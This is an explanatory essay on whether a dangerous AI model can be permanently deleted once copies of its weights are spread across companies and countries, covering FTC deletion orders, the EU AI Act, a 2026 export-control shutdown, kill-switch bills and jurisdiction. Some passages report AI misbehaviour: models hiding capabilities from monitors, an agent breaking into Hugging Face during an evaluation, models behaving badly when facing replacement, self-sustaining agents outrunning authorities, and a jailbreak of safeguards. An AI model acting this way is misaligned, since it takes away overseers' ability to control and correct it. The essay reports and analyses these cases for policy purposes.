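# Can a dangerous AI system be permanently deleted when copies may exist in other countries?

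## What would permanent deletion of an AI system mean?

Permanent deletion of an AI system means that nobody, anywhere, can run it again. A government might want this for a model that had helped someone make a weapon, or for one that had begun to work against the people in charge of it. It can order the company that built the model to switch it off or destroy it. But a model is a set of computer files that anyone with access can copy, and the copies may be in countries whose governments have no interest in helping. Whether the order is enough depends on how many copies there are, who has them and where they are. The government does not know this, and quite possibly the company does not either.

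*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) defines a system as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm itself, can substantially help to build a system that can, or could be modified to do either. "Dangerous" has the same meaning here. It therefore includes a model that has harmed nobody and refuses harmful requests, if a competent engineer could retrain it to comply.

### What there is to delete

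The central part of an AI system is its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them and is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download them. Weights are stored as ordinary files. The download page for *Kimi K2.7 Code*, another Moonshot AI model, lists 87 files totaling 595 GB. Nearly all of that is in 64 numbered weight files of roughly 10 GB each. The main configuration file, which describes how the numbers fit together, is about 5 KB.

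Weights do nothing until someone runs them to produce outputs, which is called inference. Inference requires AI chips (usually GPUs) and a program known as an inference engine. The model generally also runs inside a "harness", software that gives it tasks, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and returns the results to it. A model that acts over many steps in this way is called an agent. Harnesses are fairly interchangeable. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* scored 72.9 on the company's own coding test in Moonshot's harness and 73.7 in Claude Code, a harness from Moonshot's American competitor Anthropic. A government that destroyed the harness but left the weights would therefore achieve very little.

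Agents have two further parts, stored memory and credentials. Using a model does not normally change its weights, so anything the system needs to remember must be stored elsewhere. Developers who use Kimi K3, for example, must send the model's earlier messages, including its reasoning, back to it at every turn. Agents that work for days also keep notes and files. Credentials are the passwords, access keys and payment accounts that an agent uses to get into other computers and buy things. Both memory and credentials can remain after the weights are deleted, and somebody could give them to a different model, which might then carry on with the same work. Cancelling the credentials may stop an agent within the hour, but it does not delete the weights.

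Still, a deletion campaign would focus mainly on the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organization, examined how developers could protect weights from theft. It concluded that a thief who has the weights also needs only the computing power for inference, which is cheap, and the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

### Why there are so many copies

Copying a model costs almost nothing compared with making one. By Barnett's figures, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while the finished model runs on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the top open models take up around 1 TB. Those of Kimi K3, released in July, are larger than most at 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). They fit on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in about three and a half hours. The size also depends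 on the precision of each stored number. At two bytes each, 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 TB, but Moonshot publishes most of them at about half a byte. A copy stored at lower precision can therefore be much smaller than the original and share no file with it, so a search by digital fingerprint can miss it.

AI companies routinely copy their own models as part of normal business, so copies multiply even without theft or leaks. A single set of chips cannot serve millions of users, so a company runs many instances of the model in parallel, each with its own copy of the weights. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of "full-weight replicas" that serves customers, staff, automated tests and the training process.

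Training also uses many running copies of a model. In reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success, most of the hardware runs the model. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for this stage of training its Beam model, with 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs running the model for each GPU updating its weights. The running copies fetched each new version from the training machines and passed it to one another.

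*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose weights were on two continents and handled by two companies before any customer had used the finished version. The model has about a trillion parameters and was built for the coding tool Cursor. At every training step, the developers uploaded a few gigabytes of weight changes to shared cloud storage. Clusters in the United States and Europe, which had no direct connection to the training cluster, downloaded the changes and each rebuilt the full weights. A second company, Fireworks AI, ran this part of the operation.

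Developers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a hardware failure. Beam's first training phase, on 6,144 GPUs, went through 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, and without checkpoints each of those failures would have meant starting over. One save may produce two sets of weights. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) records a 923 GB checkpoint for resuming training and another of about 225 GB for serving and testing the model. Good engineering practice is to make sure that no single accident can destroy the model. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes keeping partial checkpoints in the memory of the local machine and its neighbors and full ones in remote storage. Companies may also keep several old checkpoints so that they can choose among them. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes comparing checkpoints of the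 Ling 2.0 models to find the most promising one for the next stage of training.

Some copies arise by mistake. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from model training, warns of a folder that appears to be on the shared network drive but is on the local disk of a temporary work environment. An engineer successfully downloads a 152 GB model there, but the file is missing from the next environment. Training may even continue from a stale copy that everyone had forgotten. An employee who honestly listed every model on the network drive would miss a copy saved in that local folder.

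The raw number of copies can overstate the difficulty of deletion. Weights in a chip's memory disappear when the power goes off, many stray files disappear with the temporary environment that held them, and nearly all the copies described so far are on machines that the developer or its contractors control. A careful company could probably account for most of them. Permanent deletion would require finding the rest too, because a single surviving copy can be duplicated any number of times.

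### Three goals that go by the same name

Politicians and journalists use "shut down", "ban" and "delete" more or less interchangeably. The words can refer to three quite different goals, each harder than the one before:

1. The system stops running.
2. The holders erase every known copy.
3. No copy can ever run again.

A shutdown order is a legal command to stop running a model or to cut off access to it. When a single provider runs the model, compliance is easy to confirm because the service stops responding. When many independent hosts run copies, the useful measure is the takedown rate, the share of running copies that authorities or hosts remove in a given period. In either case the weights may survive, and anyone who has them can restart the system once enforcement eases.

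A deletion order is a legal command to destroy a model's weights and any copies under the recipient's control. Governments already have some power to issue such orders. Erasing a copy cannot be undone, but erasure covers only the copies that somebody has listed. It leaves out dormant copies, which are weights that sit in storage without running and so leave few traces. In *A.I.'s un-learning problem* (Pastis, 2023), the AI commentator Lance Elliot says that a company can easily reinstate a deleted model because other digital copies probably exist.

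A deletion order also has to define what counts as a copy. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, which Cursor's developers then trained further. If a government had banned Kimi K2.5 and deleted every identical file, Composer 2 would have survived, along with much of what Kimi K2.5 had learned. An order to delete a dangerous model therefore has to cover compressed versions and models retrained from it, though the retrained models are harder to recognize.

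Deleting a model, in any of these senses, differs from removing the influence of particular data from it. Pastis describes the case of James Zou, a Stanford researcher who had trained a model on health records from the UK Biobank and then received an email saying that some participants had withdrawn. Zou wanted to keep the model but remove those participants' influence. This is hard because their influence is spread throughout the weights, and one expert told Pastis that the only way was to retrain the model from scratch. Deleting a whole model doesn't require examining its weights, but it does require finding every copy. A model may still be dangerous after a patient's influence has been removed, and a company that destroys a model may still have the data to train another.

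### What it takes for no copy to run again

An AI system is permanently deleted only if somebody knows where all the copies are, somebody has power over each holder, there is proof that the holders erased their copies, and nobody builds the system again.

Each of these can fail while the other three hold. RAND recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, as a precondition for many other forms of security and control, and warns that a thief can still get the weights if one less secure copy exists elsewhere. Deletion would likewise fail if one copy were missed. A state's power over the holders is limited by its enforcement jurisdiction, the ability to compel compliance with its orders, which normally ends at its own border. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. A country that had erased everything might be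 unable to convince its rivals, which would give them a reason to keep their own copies. A model might also be rebuilt after its weights were deleted. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the know-how behind a model is spread over source code, documents and people's heads.

The existence of copies matters less if none of them can run. In principle, a government could use inference monitoring, which means checking what AI chips are running, to detect a banned model. But if the model can run on a few GPUs, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters, and Barnett thinks it would be far cheaper never to train such a model.

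Erasing every copy of a model is difficult even when everyone cooperates. Suppose that exactly 20 copies exist and authorities must find and erase each one. If each attempt has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If each attempt has a 95% chance, the figure falls to about 36%. To be 99% sure of erasing all 20, the authorities would need a success rate of about 99.95% on each. With 1,000 copies and a 99% success rate on each, the chance of erasing them all is about one in 23,000.

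The calculation assumes that each deletion succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is seldom true in practice. If one company holds all 20 copies and erases them with a single tool that either works everywhere or fails everywhere, the chance of complete success goes back up to 99%. A shared problem can also lower the chance. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the company has an undisclosed backup site. The 82% then falls to 74%, and the 36% to 32%. Even if all 20 known copies were certain to be deleted, the chance of complete success would be only 90%, because the backup site might hold others. Past a certain point, a government gains more from looking for undisclosed copies than from rechecking the known ones.

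### Out of one nation's reach, or out of every nation's

How hard it is to delete a missing copy depends greatly on where it is. A government that wants a copy deleted has no power over a rented server abroad, but the host country's government can seize the server and may do so if asked. If the host government will not or cannot act on the request, the copy stays where it is for now. If it is unwilling rather than unable, bargaining, pressure or a change of government might remove the obstacle.

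Other copies are beyond the reach of every nation, so even a treaty signed by every government would not be enough to delete them. The simplest example is a copy on a drive in a drawer. The country it is in has full power to destroy it, but nobody there knows it exists. Another example would be a self-sustaining agent, an AI system that can pay for its own computing and restart itself elsewhere without a human operator, if it could move faster than the authorities could trace it.

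How a model got out largely determines which kind of copy a government has to deal with. When a developer has shared the weights with a limited group, Barnett thinks authorities might still be able to step in, though they would have great trouble verifying that nobody had passed the weights on. Once a model is public, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of it. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, in November 2026 under a license that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, with conditions for large businesses, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Seven providers were already selling access to the original Kimi K3 when Willison wrote about its release. A government could easily find those providers because they advertise, but it would have no comparable way to find people who had downloaded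 the files and kept them at home.

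## What can governments already order a company to do with a dangerous model?

Of those who hold copies of a model, the company that built it is the easiest for a government to reach, provided the company is in that government's country. American regulators have been ordering companies to delete models since 2019, but because the companies had misused people's data, not because anyone suggested the models could help make a weapon. Newer powers do cover dangerous models, and they let a government stop a model or take it off the market. They generally leave the weights in place, and a company could be fined for erasing them under one bill now before the US Congress.

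### Deletion orders for misused data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, first used the remedy against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. The company had taken personal information from Facebook users under false pretenses and used it to train algorithms for targeting advertisements. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) recounts that in November 2019 the FTC ordered the company to delete both the information and any "algorithms or equations" that came from it "in whole or in part". *FTC Issues Final Order in Cambridge Analytica Case*, by the law firm Hunton, reports that the company also had to identify everyone with whom it had shared the information. A campaign to delete a dangerous model would need a similar list of everyone who had received a copy.

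It is doubtful that anyone was left to carry out the order. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. Its former chief executive, Alexander Nix, and Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app that collected the data, did settle. The FTC required them, too, to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it.

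Later orders went to companies that were still in business. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, trained face recognition software on its users' pictures and misled them about how it used the pictures and whether it deleted them. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, along with any models or algorithms developed from users' pictures. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy the models and had to confirm in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The FTC used nearly identical language in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected children's information through a weight-loss app.

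In 2023 the camera maker Ring had to destroy models developed from its customers' video recordings "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". That exception would seriously weaken an order against a dangerous model, because the company is usually the one that knows what is feasible. The closest case to a dangerous model is probably Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly identified customers as criminals. The FTC objected to what the system did as well as to how Rite Aid had handled data. But its 2024 order still defined the models to be deleted by their origin, as those derived from customers' photos and videos.

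A sworn statement gives a company's officers a strong reason to tell the truth, since lying would be a crime, but they can only swear to the copies they know about.

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, accepts that model deletion has real advantages. A model can keep revealing private information, or making inferences from it, after the company has erased the data, and a company allowed to keep the model still profits from breaking the law. But Wilf-Townsend objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which the whole model must be deleted if any fraction of the training data was unlawful, however little that fraction contributed to the model's value or to any harm. The rule applies regardless of whether the company knew or what the model is worth to other people. FTC officials have defended the remedy as a form of disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up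 the gains from a wrong. Ordinary disgorgement, however, must be proportionate to those gains and causally linked to the wrong.

The legal basis for ordering model deletion was also weak when Wilf-Townsend wrote. No statute specifically addressed it, no court had ruled on it, and the FTC relied on its broad power to order suitable relief. The FTC had also used the remedy inconsistently. In a 2023 case over children's voice recordings, it barred Amazon from using improperly kept recordings to improve its models but let the company keep its existing models. Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts consider how culpable the company was, weigh the hardship on each side, and ask whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

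Private parties have also started to ask for deletion. The New York Times asked the court in its copyright suit against OpenAI to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. The Copyright Act allows courts to order the destruction of items used to make unlawful copies. Such an order against a leading model would be by far the largest deletion order yet, but it would not depend on whether the model was dangerous.

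The remedy therefore depends on a data violation, whether or not the model is dangerous. An agency could use it to make a company destroy a harmless photo sorter, but would have no clear way to use it against a model that can design a pathogen if all its training data was lawful. The agency might look for a data violation as a pretext, since the largest models learn from so much material that some of it was probably obtained unlawfully. That would be a poor basis for an emergency order, which has to work within hours and survive a challenge in court. A government could still borrow the wording "in whole or in part", which would cover many retrained versions of a model, at least those that the company itself holds.

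### Recall from the European market

The European Union's AI Act comes closer because it bases the power on risk. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the Union. It can begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the provider may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

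Although the Act calls this a "request," a provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Providers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

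The terms "withdraw" and "recall" come from product safety law and fit physical products better than files. The Act defines both for AI systems. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall means getting the system returned to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider could do all of this and still have the weights. For a model that runs only on the provider's servers, recall would amount to closing European customers' access. An open-weight model can't be returned the way a physical product can, because each person who downloaded it has a complete copy. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the recall power would not cover a dangerous prototype still in the laboratory.

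### The June 2026 export-control order

In June 2026 the US government used an export control law to bring about a worldwide shutdown of two AI models in one evening. Anthropic had released both on June 9 as versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners working on cyber defense. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

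The restriction applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

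The government was worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. But if it is right, the order took away from Anthropic's customers an ability that people could still get from a Chinese competitor.

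The legal basis was shaky too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license for some export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a customer who questions a model never sees its weights or source code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The regulation cited in the letter also concerned military-intelligence uses in particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign national. The department could reply that someone who asks a model enough questions can train a copycat on the answers. This is a stretch, according to the essay, because the rules do not treat a potential transfer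 as a release.

The same reasoning gives the government a stronger position over the weights themselves. Giving a foreigner access to the weights is probably a release of technology, so the government may well be able to use export law to stop a company from sending a copy abroad. But the rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated. A developer that had published its weights could argue that the rules no longer covered them, at the point when copies would be hardest to find.

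The department never had to win the argument. Members of Congress wrote to ask about the order on June 18, and the company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew all the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quick notice of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and computing power for joint research.

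Both models were available again on July 1. Anthropic could restore them quickly because the order had concerned access, and the company had kept the weights. If the government had ordered deletion on June 12, it would have destroyed a product that Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people used, over a problem that took less than three weeks to resolve.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create such a process. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 as H.R. 9917. The Department of Homeland Security would be in charge, acting through the head of its cybersecurity agency.

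A company would be covered only if it met three conditions. The computing power used to develop its AI system must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, and it must offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar. The revenue condition could exclude a new model for months, since a system released in June would have earned nothing the year before. A developer that only publishes weights for others to download might also be excluded. The department could close both gaps, because it would have to update the definitions every year and consider how companies make their weights available.

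Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring a graduated response, in which a company could slow the model, limit its computing power or disable one capability before shutting it down. Operations that depend on the model might be moved to a backup or an earlier version. These options matter because a hospital or power company may rely on the model the government wants to stop, and the bill requires the department to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

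The emergency power depends on a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting unauthorized access to its own weights.

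The department could issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident had occurred. A model would not meet that condition just by being capable of something terrible, but it might if it concealed that capability from a monitor.

Under the bill, events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count as incidents. This seems sensible, because developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests and should not be punished for finding it, but it might exclude the event that preceded the bill. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers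 systems offered to third parties. A department lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agent reached a real company's computers, but it would be better if the bill made this clear.

After an order, the company would have to notify users and operators as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

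The company would also have to preserve the model's weights. Violating this duty or an emergency order carries the bill's highest penalty, up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. So a company that destroyed the model in response to a shutdown order could face the same maximum fine as one that refused to shut it down.

### The rival bills

The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the House as H.R. 9925, would let the government act before anyone was hurt. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must be able to cause the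 harm in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, unlike the Kill Switch Act, has no revenue test for these orders, so an unreleased prototype could qualify.

It also covers altered copies. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would extend to versions that somebody had retrained, compressed or merged with another model, and to new models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would not bind an unconnected person with a downloaded copy.

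FRONTIER orders would be temporary. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order at most 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order on the basis of a new finding. The Secretary would also have to lift an order once the risk had passed. These rules suit a suspension but would make little sense for deletion, because lifting the order would not restore the model. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to up to 10 years in prison.

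The bill's definition of catastrophic risk mentions a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but the emergency power leaves out storage. The Secretary could forbid a company to run the model while the company kept the weights, and no emergency provision expressly lets the Secretary order their destruction. The bill would also make these provisions the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, a future administration would have difficulty repeating the June letter on those grounds or finding a deletion power in an older law.

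Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that no text had been published and that the extent of the power was still under discussion. Blocking a release could help with deletion more than any later order, because the developer and its contractors would still hold most of the copies. Senator John Kennedy was also preparing a kill switch bill that month. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that there was no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills.

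None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. H.R. 9917 was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed H.R. 9925 as pending in Energy and Commerce. Lieu wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Lieu will be part of the House leadership. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. In the meantime, the leading companies have signed an accord with President Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

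### Why the weights usually survive a shutdown

A government has reason to require a company to preserve a model even after declaring it too dangerous to run, because the weights are part of the evidence in the investigation that follows a serious incident. Logs record what the model did on one occasion, but with the weights, investigators can run it again in isolation, change the circumstances and find out what triggered its behavior. They might learn whether the model would also have resisted a different operator or whether an attacker had planted the behavior. A company that expects to be sued also has a general duty under American law to keep relevant evidence, and a court may punish it for destroying the model.

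Safety researchers want such models for much the same reason. A model that has learned to hide its abilities from a monitor is rare, and researchers can use it to test better monitors. With only a written account of the failure, they can't check whether a new method would have caught it.

Some developers have also promised to keep models that they retire in the ordinary way. In November 2025, Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of old models for research, users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Some of its models had also behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and the company hoped that preservation would make this less likely. A legal order to delete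 a model would override the pledge, but a company with such a policy will have built its storage so that old weights are hard to lose.

Companies' own emergency systems likewise stop models without erasing them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes a central system that can stop a job's model output (a job is one computing task on its machines) within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is far quicker than any procedure in the bills, and an agent can do a lot of damage in the time it takes to serve a letter. The weights remain in storage afterwards. OpenAI also reportedly decommissioned a research prototype after the July incident. "Decommissioned" could mean that the company erased every checkpoint, or only that nobody there is allowed to run the model any more. A government that wanted every checkpoint erased would have to say so explicitly.

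### Whether to keep a guarded copy

If a government had the power to order deletion, it would have to decide whether to allow one copy to be kept offline under heavy guard.

Besides research and evidence, the best argument for keeping a guarded copy is that it would help investigators find the others. They could compare the weights or answers of a suspicious model found abroad with those of the original, which would be useful if someone had compressed or retrained it. Defenders could also use the guarded copy to work out what an attacker with a stolen one might do. Keeping a copy would also make it easier for governments to correct their mistakes. The June order rested on a report whose importance Anthropic disputed from the first day, and everyone could reconsider it because nothing had been destroyed.

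But a guarded copy could still be stolen or leaked. If the chance of that were 1% a year, it would be about 18% over 20 years, and the consequences would be the same as if nobody had deleted anything. Insiders might be tempted to run the copy, and so might a later government that decided it needed the model's abilities. Rival countries would know the copy existed, and would be unlikely to erase their own on the assurance that this one was only for research.

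Whether it is better to keep or destroy the preserved copy depends on how many others remain. If thousands of people have already downloaded the model, one more copy in a vault adds almost no danger and may help defenders a great deal. Once the vault holds the last copy, all the remaining danger from existing copies comes from that one, and it is no longer needed to find others. A reasonable rule would be to keep the copy under the control of someone other than the developer until the search and the investigation end, and then to destroy it in front of witnesses. It is hard to know when the search is over, however, and the AI Kill Switch Act sets no date on which the duty to preserve the weights would end.

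## Where does a deletion order stop at the border?

A government can order a company to delete its copies of a model anywhere in the world, and can usually make the company obey if the company has staff, money or customers in that government's country. The government cannot send officers to erase files from a data center in another country unless that country agrees, so a person abroad who has a copy and no ties to the government's country can ignore the order.

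### Making a rule and enforcing it

The classic case on the subject began on August 2, 1926, when the French steamer Lotus hit the Turkish ship Boz-Kourt on the high seas, cutting it in two and killing eight Turkish nationals. The Lotus continued to Constantinople, where the authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France objected that only French courts could try a Frenchman for what he did aboard a French ship. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, and the court ruled for Turkey in 1927.

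The court restricted enforcement abroad much more tightly than rule-making. Unless a treaty or custom allows it, the court held, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". But states have wide discretion to apply their laws to people, property and acts abroad. Turkey could prosecute Demons because the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, and it could punish him because he had come ashore. The court said it would have been unlawful for a Turkish warship at the scene to send an officer aboard the Lotus to take evidence.

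Later treaties reversed the result for collisions, and many lawyers now think a state can regulate conduct abroad only if it has a real connection to that conduct. The limit on enforcement has changed less.

A country could therefore make it a crime for anyone in the world to keep the weights of a banned model, at least if the model threatened people in that country. Someone who kept a copy abroad might be safe for years and then be arrested on a visit, as Demons was. But the arrest would not erase the copy, and police who logged in to the foreign server from their own desks to delete it would arguably be exercising power on foreign territory.

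### The company's own servers abroad

The easiest foreign copies to delete are on servers that the company owns or rents. The government orders the company to erase the files, and an employee at headquarters can do it over the network. The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017), held that a court with power over a party can restrain that party's conduct anywhere in the world where necessary to make the order effective.

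An American dispute over emails tested whether control of data matters more than its location. In December 2013, federal agents investigating drug trafficking got a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored only in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and a district court held it in contempt. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016 because it read the statute as not applying to data stored abroad. While the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the matter by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018. According to *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), the Act requires a service provider to "preserve, backup, or disclose" customers' data in its possession, custody or control, whether or not the data is in the United States. The government got a new warrant, and the Court ended the case as moot.

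An American provider therefore can't avoid a warrant by keeping the data in Ireland. But the Act is about obtaining data, and none of its three verbs means "destroy". It also concerns customers' communications and records, so a company's own model would normally fall outside it. If a thief rented space on an American company's servers in Dublin and stored a stolen model there, investigators could probably use a warrant to get the weights. The thief's copy would remain in Dublin, though, and there would be one more copy in the United States. Investigators would need another legal power to have the thief's copy erased.

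The main weakness of an order to the company is that it may conflict with the law of the country where the servers are. An Irish court, for example, might have ordered the company to preserve the same files as evidence. The law firm Shearman notes that the CLOUD Act gives companies a way to challenge requests that conflict with foreign law, and a deletion statute would need something similar. The host government might also want the model for itself, and it could disconnect the data center and post guards before headquarters sent the deletion command.

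A government's control over a company can affect users in other countries. The June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off users worldwide because the company that ran the models was American. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who warned that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Governments that share this worry have a reason to want copies in their own countries, controlled by their own companies, where an American order would be less likely to work.

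### Foreign hosts and licensees

Developers also give copies of their models to foreign companies, which run them for customers or adapt them. The legal route to deleting these copies may begin with the contract. If it allows the developer to end the license and require the company to destroy the weights, a government can order the developer to do both. A company that refuses is in breach, and the developer can sue or go to arbitration, but that might take years and end in damages rather than deletion. The developer of an open-weight model can't use this route against most of the people who have the weights.

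The government can also act directly against a host that does business on its territory. The best test of this approach is a long legal fight between Google and Equustek, a small Canadian maker of networking devices. Equustek accused a distributor, Datalink, of using its trade secrets to build a competing product. Datalink ignored several court orders, left British Columbia and went on selling from an unknown location. A Canadian court issued an arrest warrant for its principal, but nobody managed to arrest him.

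Since Equustek could not enforce court orders against Datalink, it turned to Google, which had done nothing wrong but did business in the province. Google first removed 345 pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved the material to new pages. In June 2014 the court ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 2017, with two judges dissenting. The majority reasoned that most of Datalink's buyers were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would have achieved little.

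Google complied but asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to block enforcement in the United States. The court agreed in *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), holding that the order probably conflicted with Section 230, a law that protects online services from liability for what other people publish. Equustek did not contest the case, so the court heard only Google's side.

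Google then asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to lift the order. The court refused in *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2018). The American ruling meant that nobody could enforce the order through American courts, but it did not stop a Canadian court from giving orders to a company over which it had jurisdiction. American law did not require Google to list Datalink's websites, so Google could obey both countries' laws by leaving them out.

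That reasoning would help a government that wanted a foreign host to delete a model, since most countries have no law requiring a company to keep one. It would help less where such a law exists. The Canadian courts said Google could ask them to change the order if obeying it would mean violating another country's law. If the AI Kill Switch Act passed, with its duty to preserve weights, and a Canadian court then ordered an American company to destroy a model covered by that duty, the company, unlike Google, would face such a conflict.

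Google's compliance did not put Datalink out of business. Datalink kept creating new websites, which the court added to the list. The judge took these constant efforts at evasion as evidence that the order was having an effect, and may have been right. An order to remove a banned model from popular download sites could likewise make the model harder to find, but that is a much more modest goal than deleting it.

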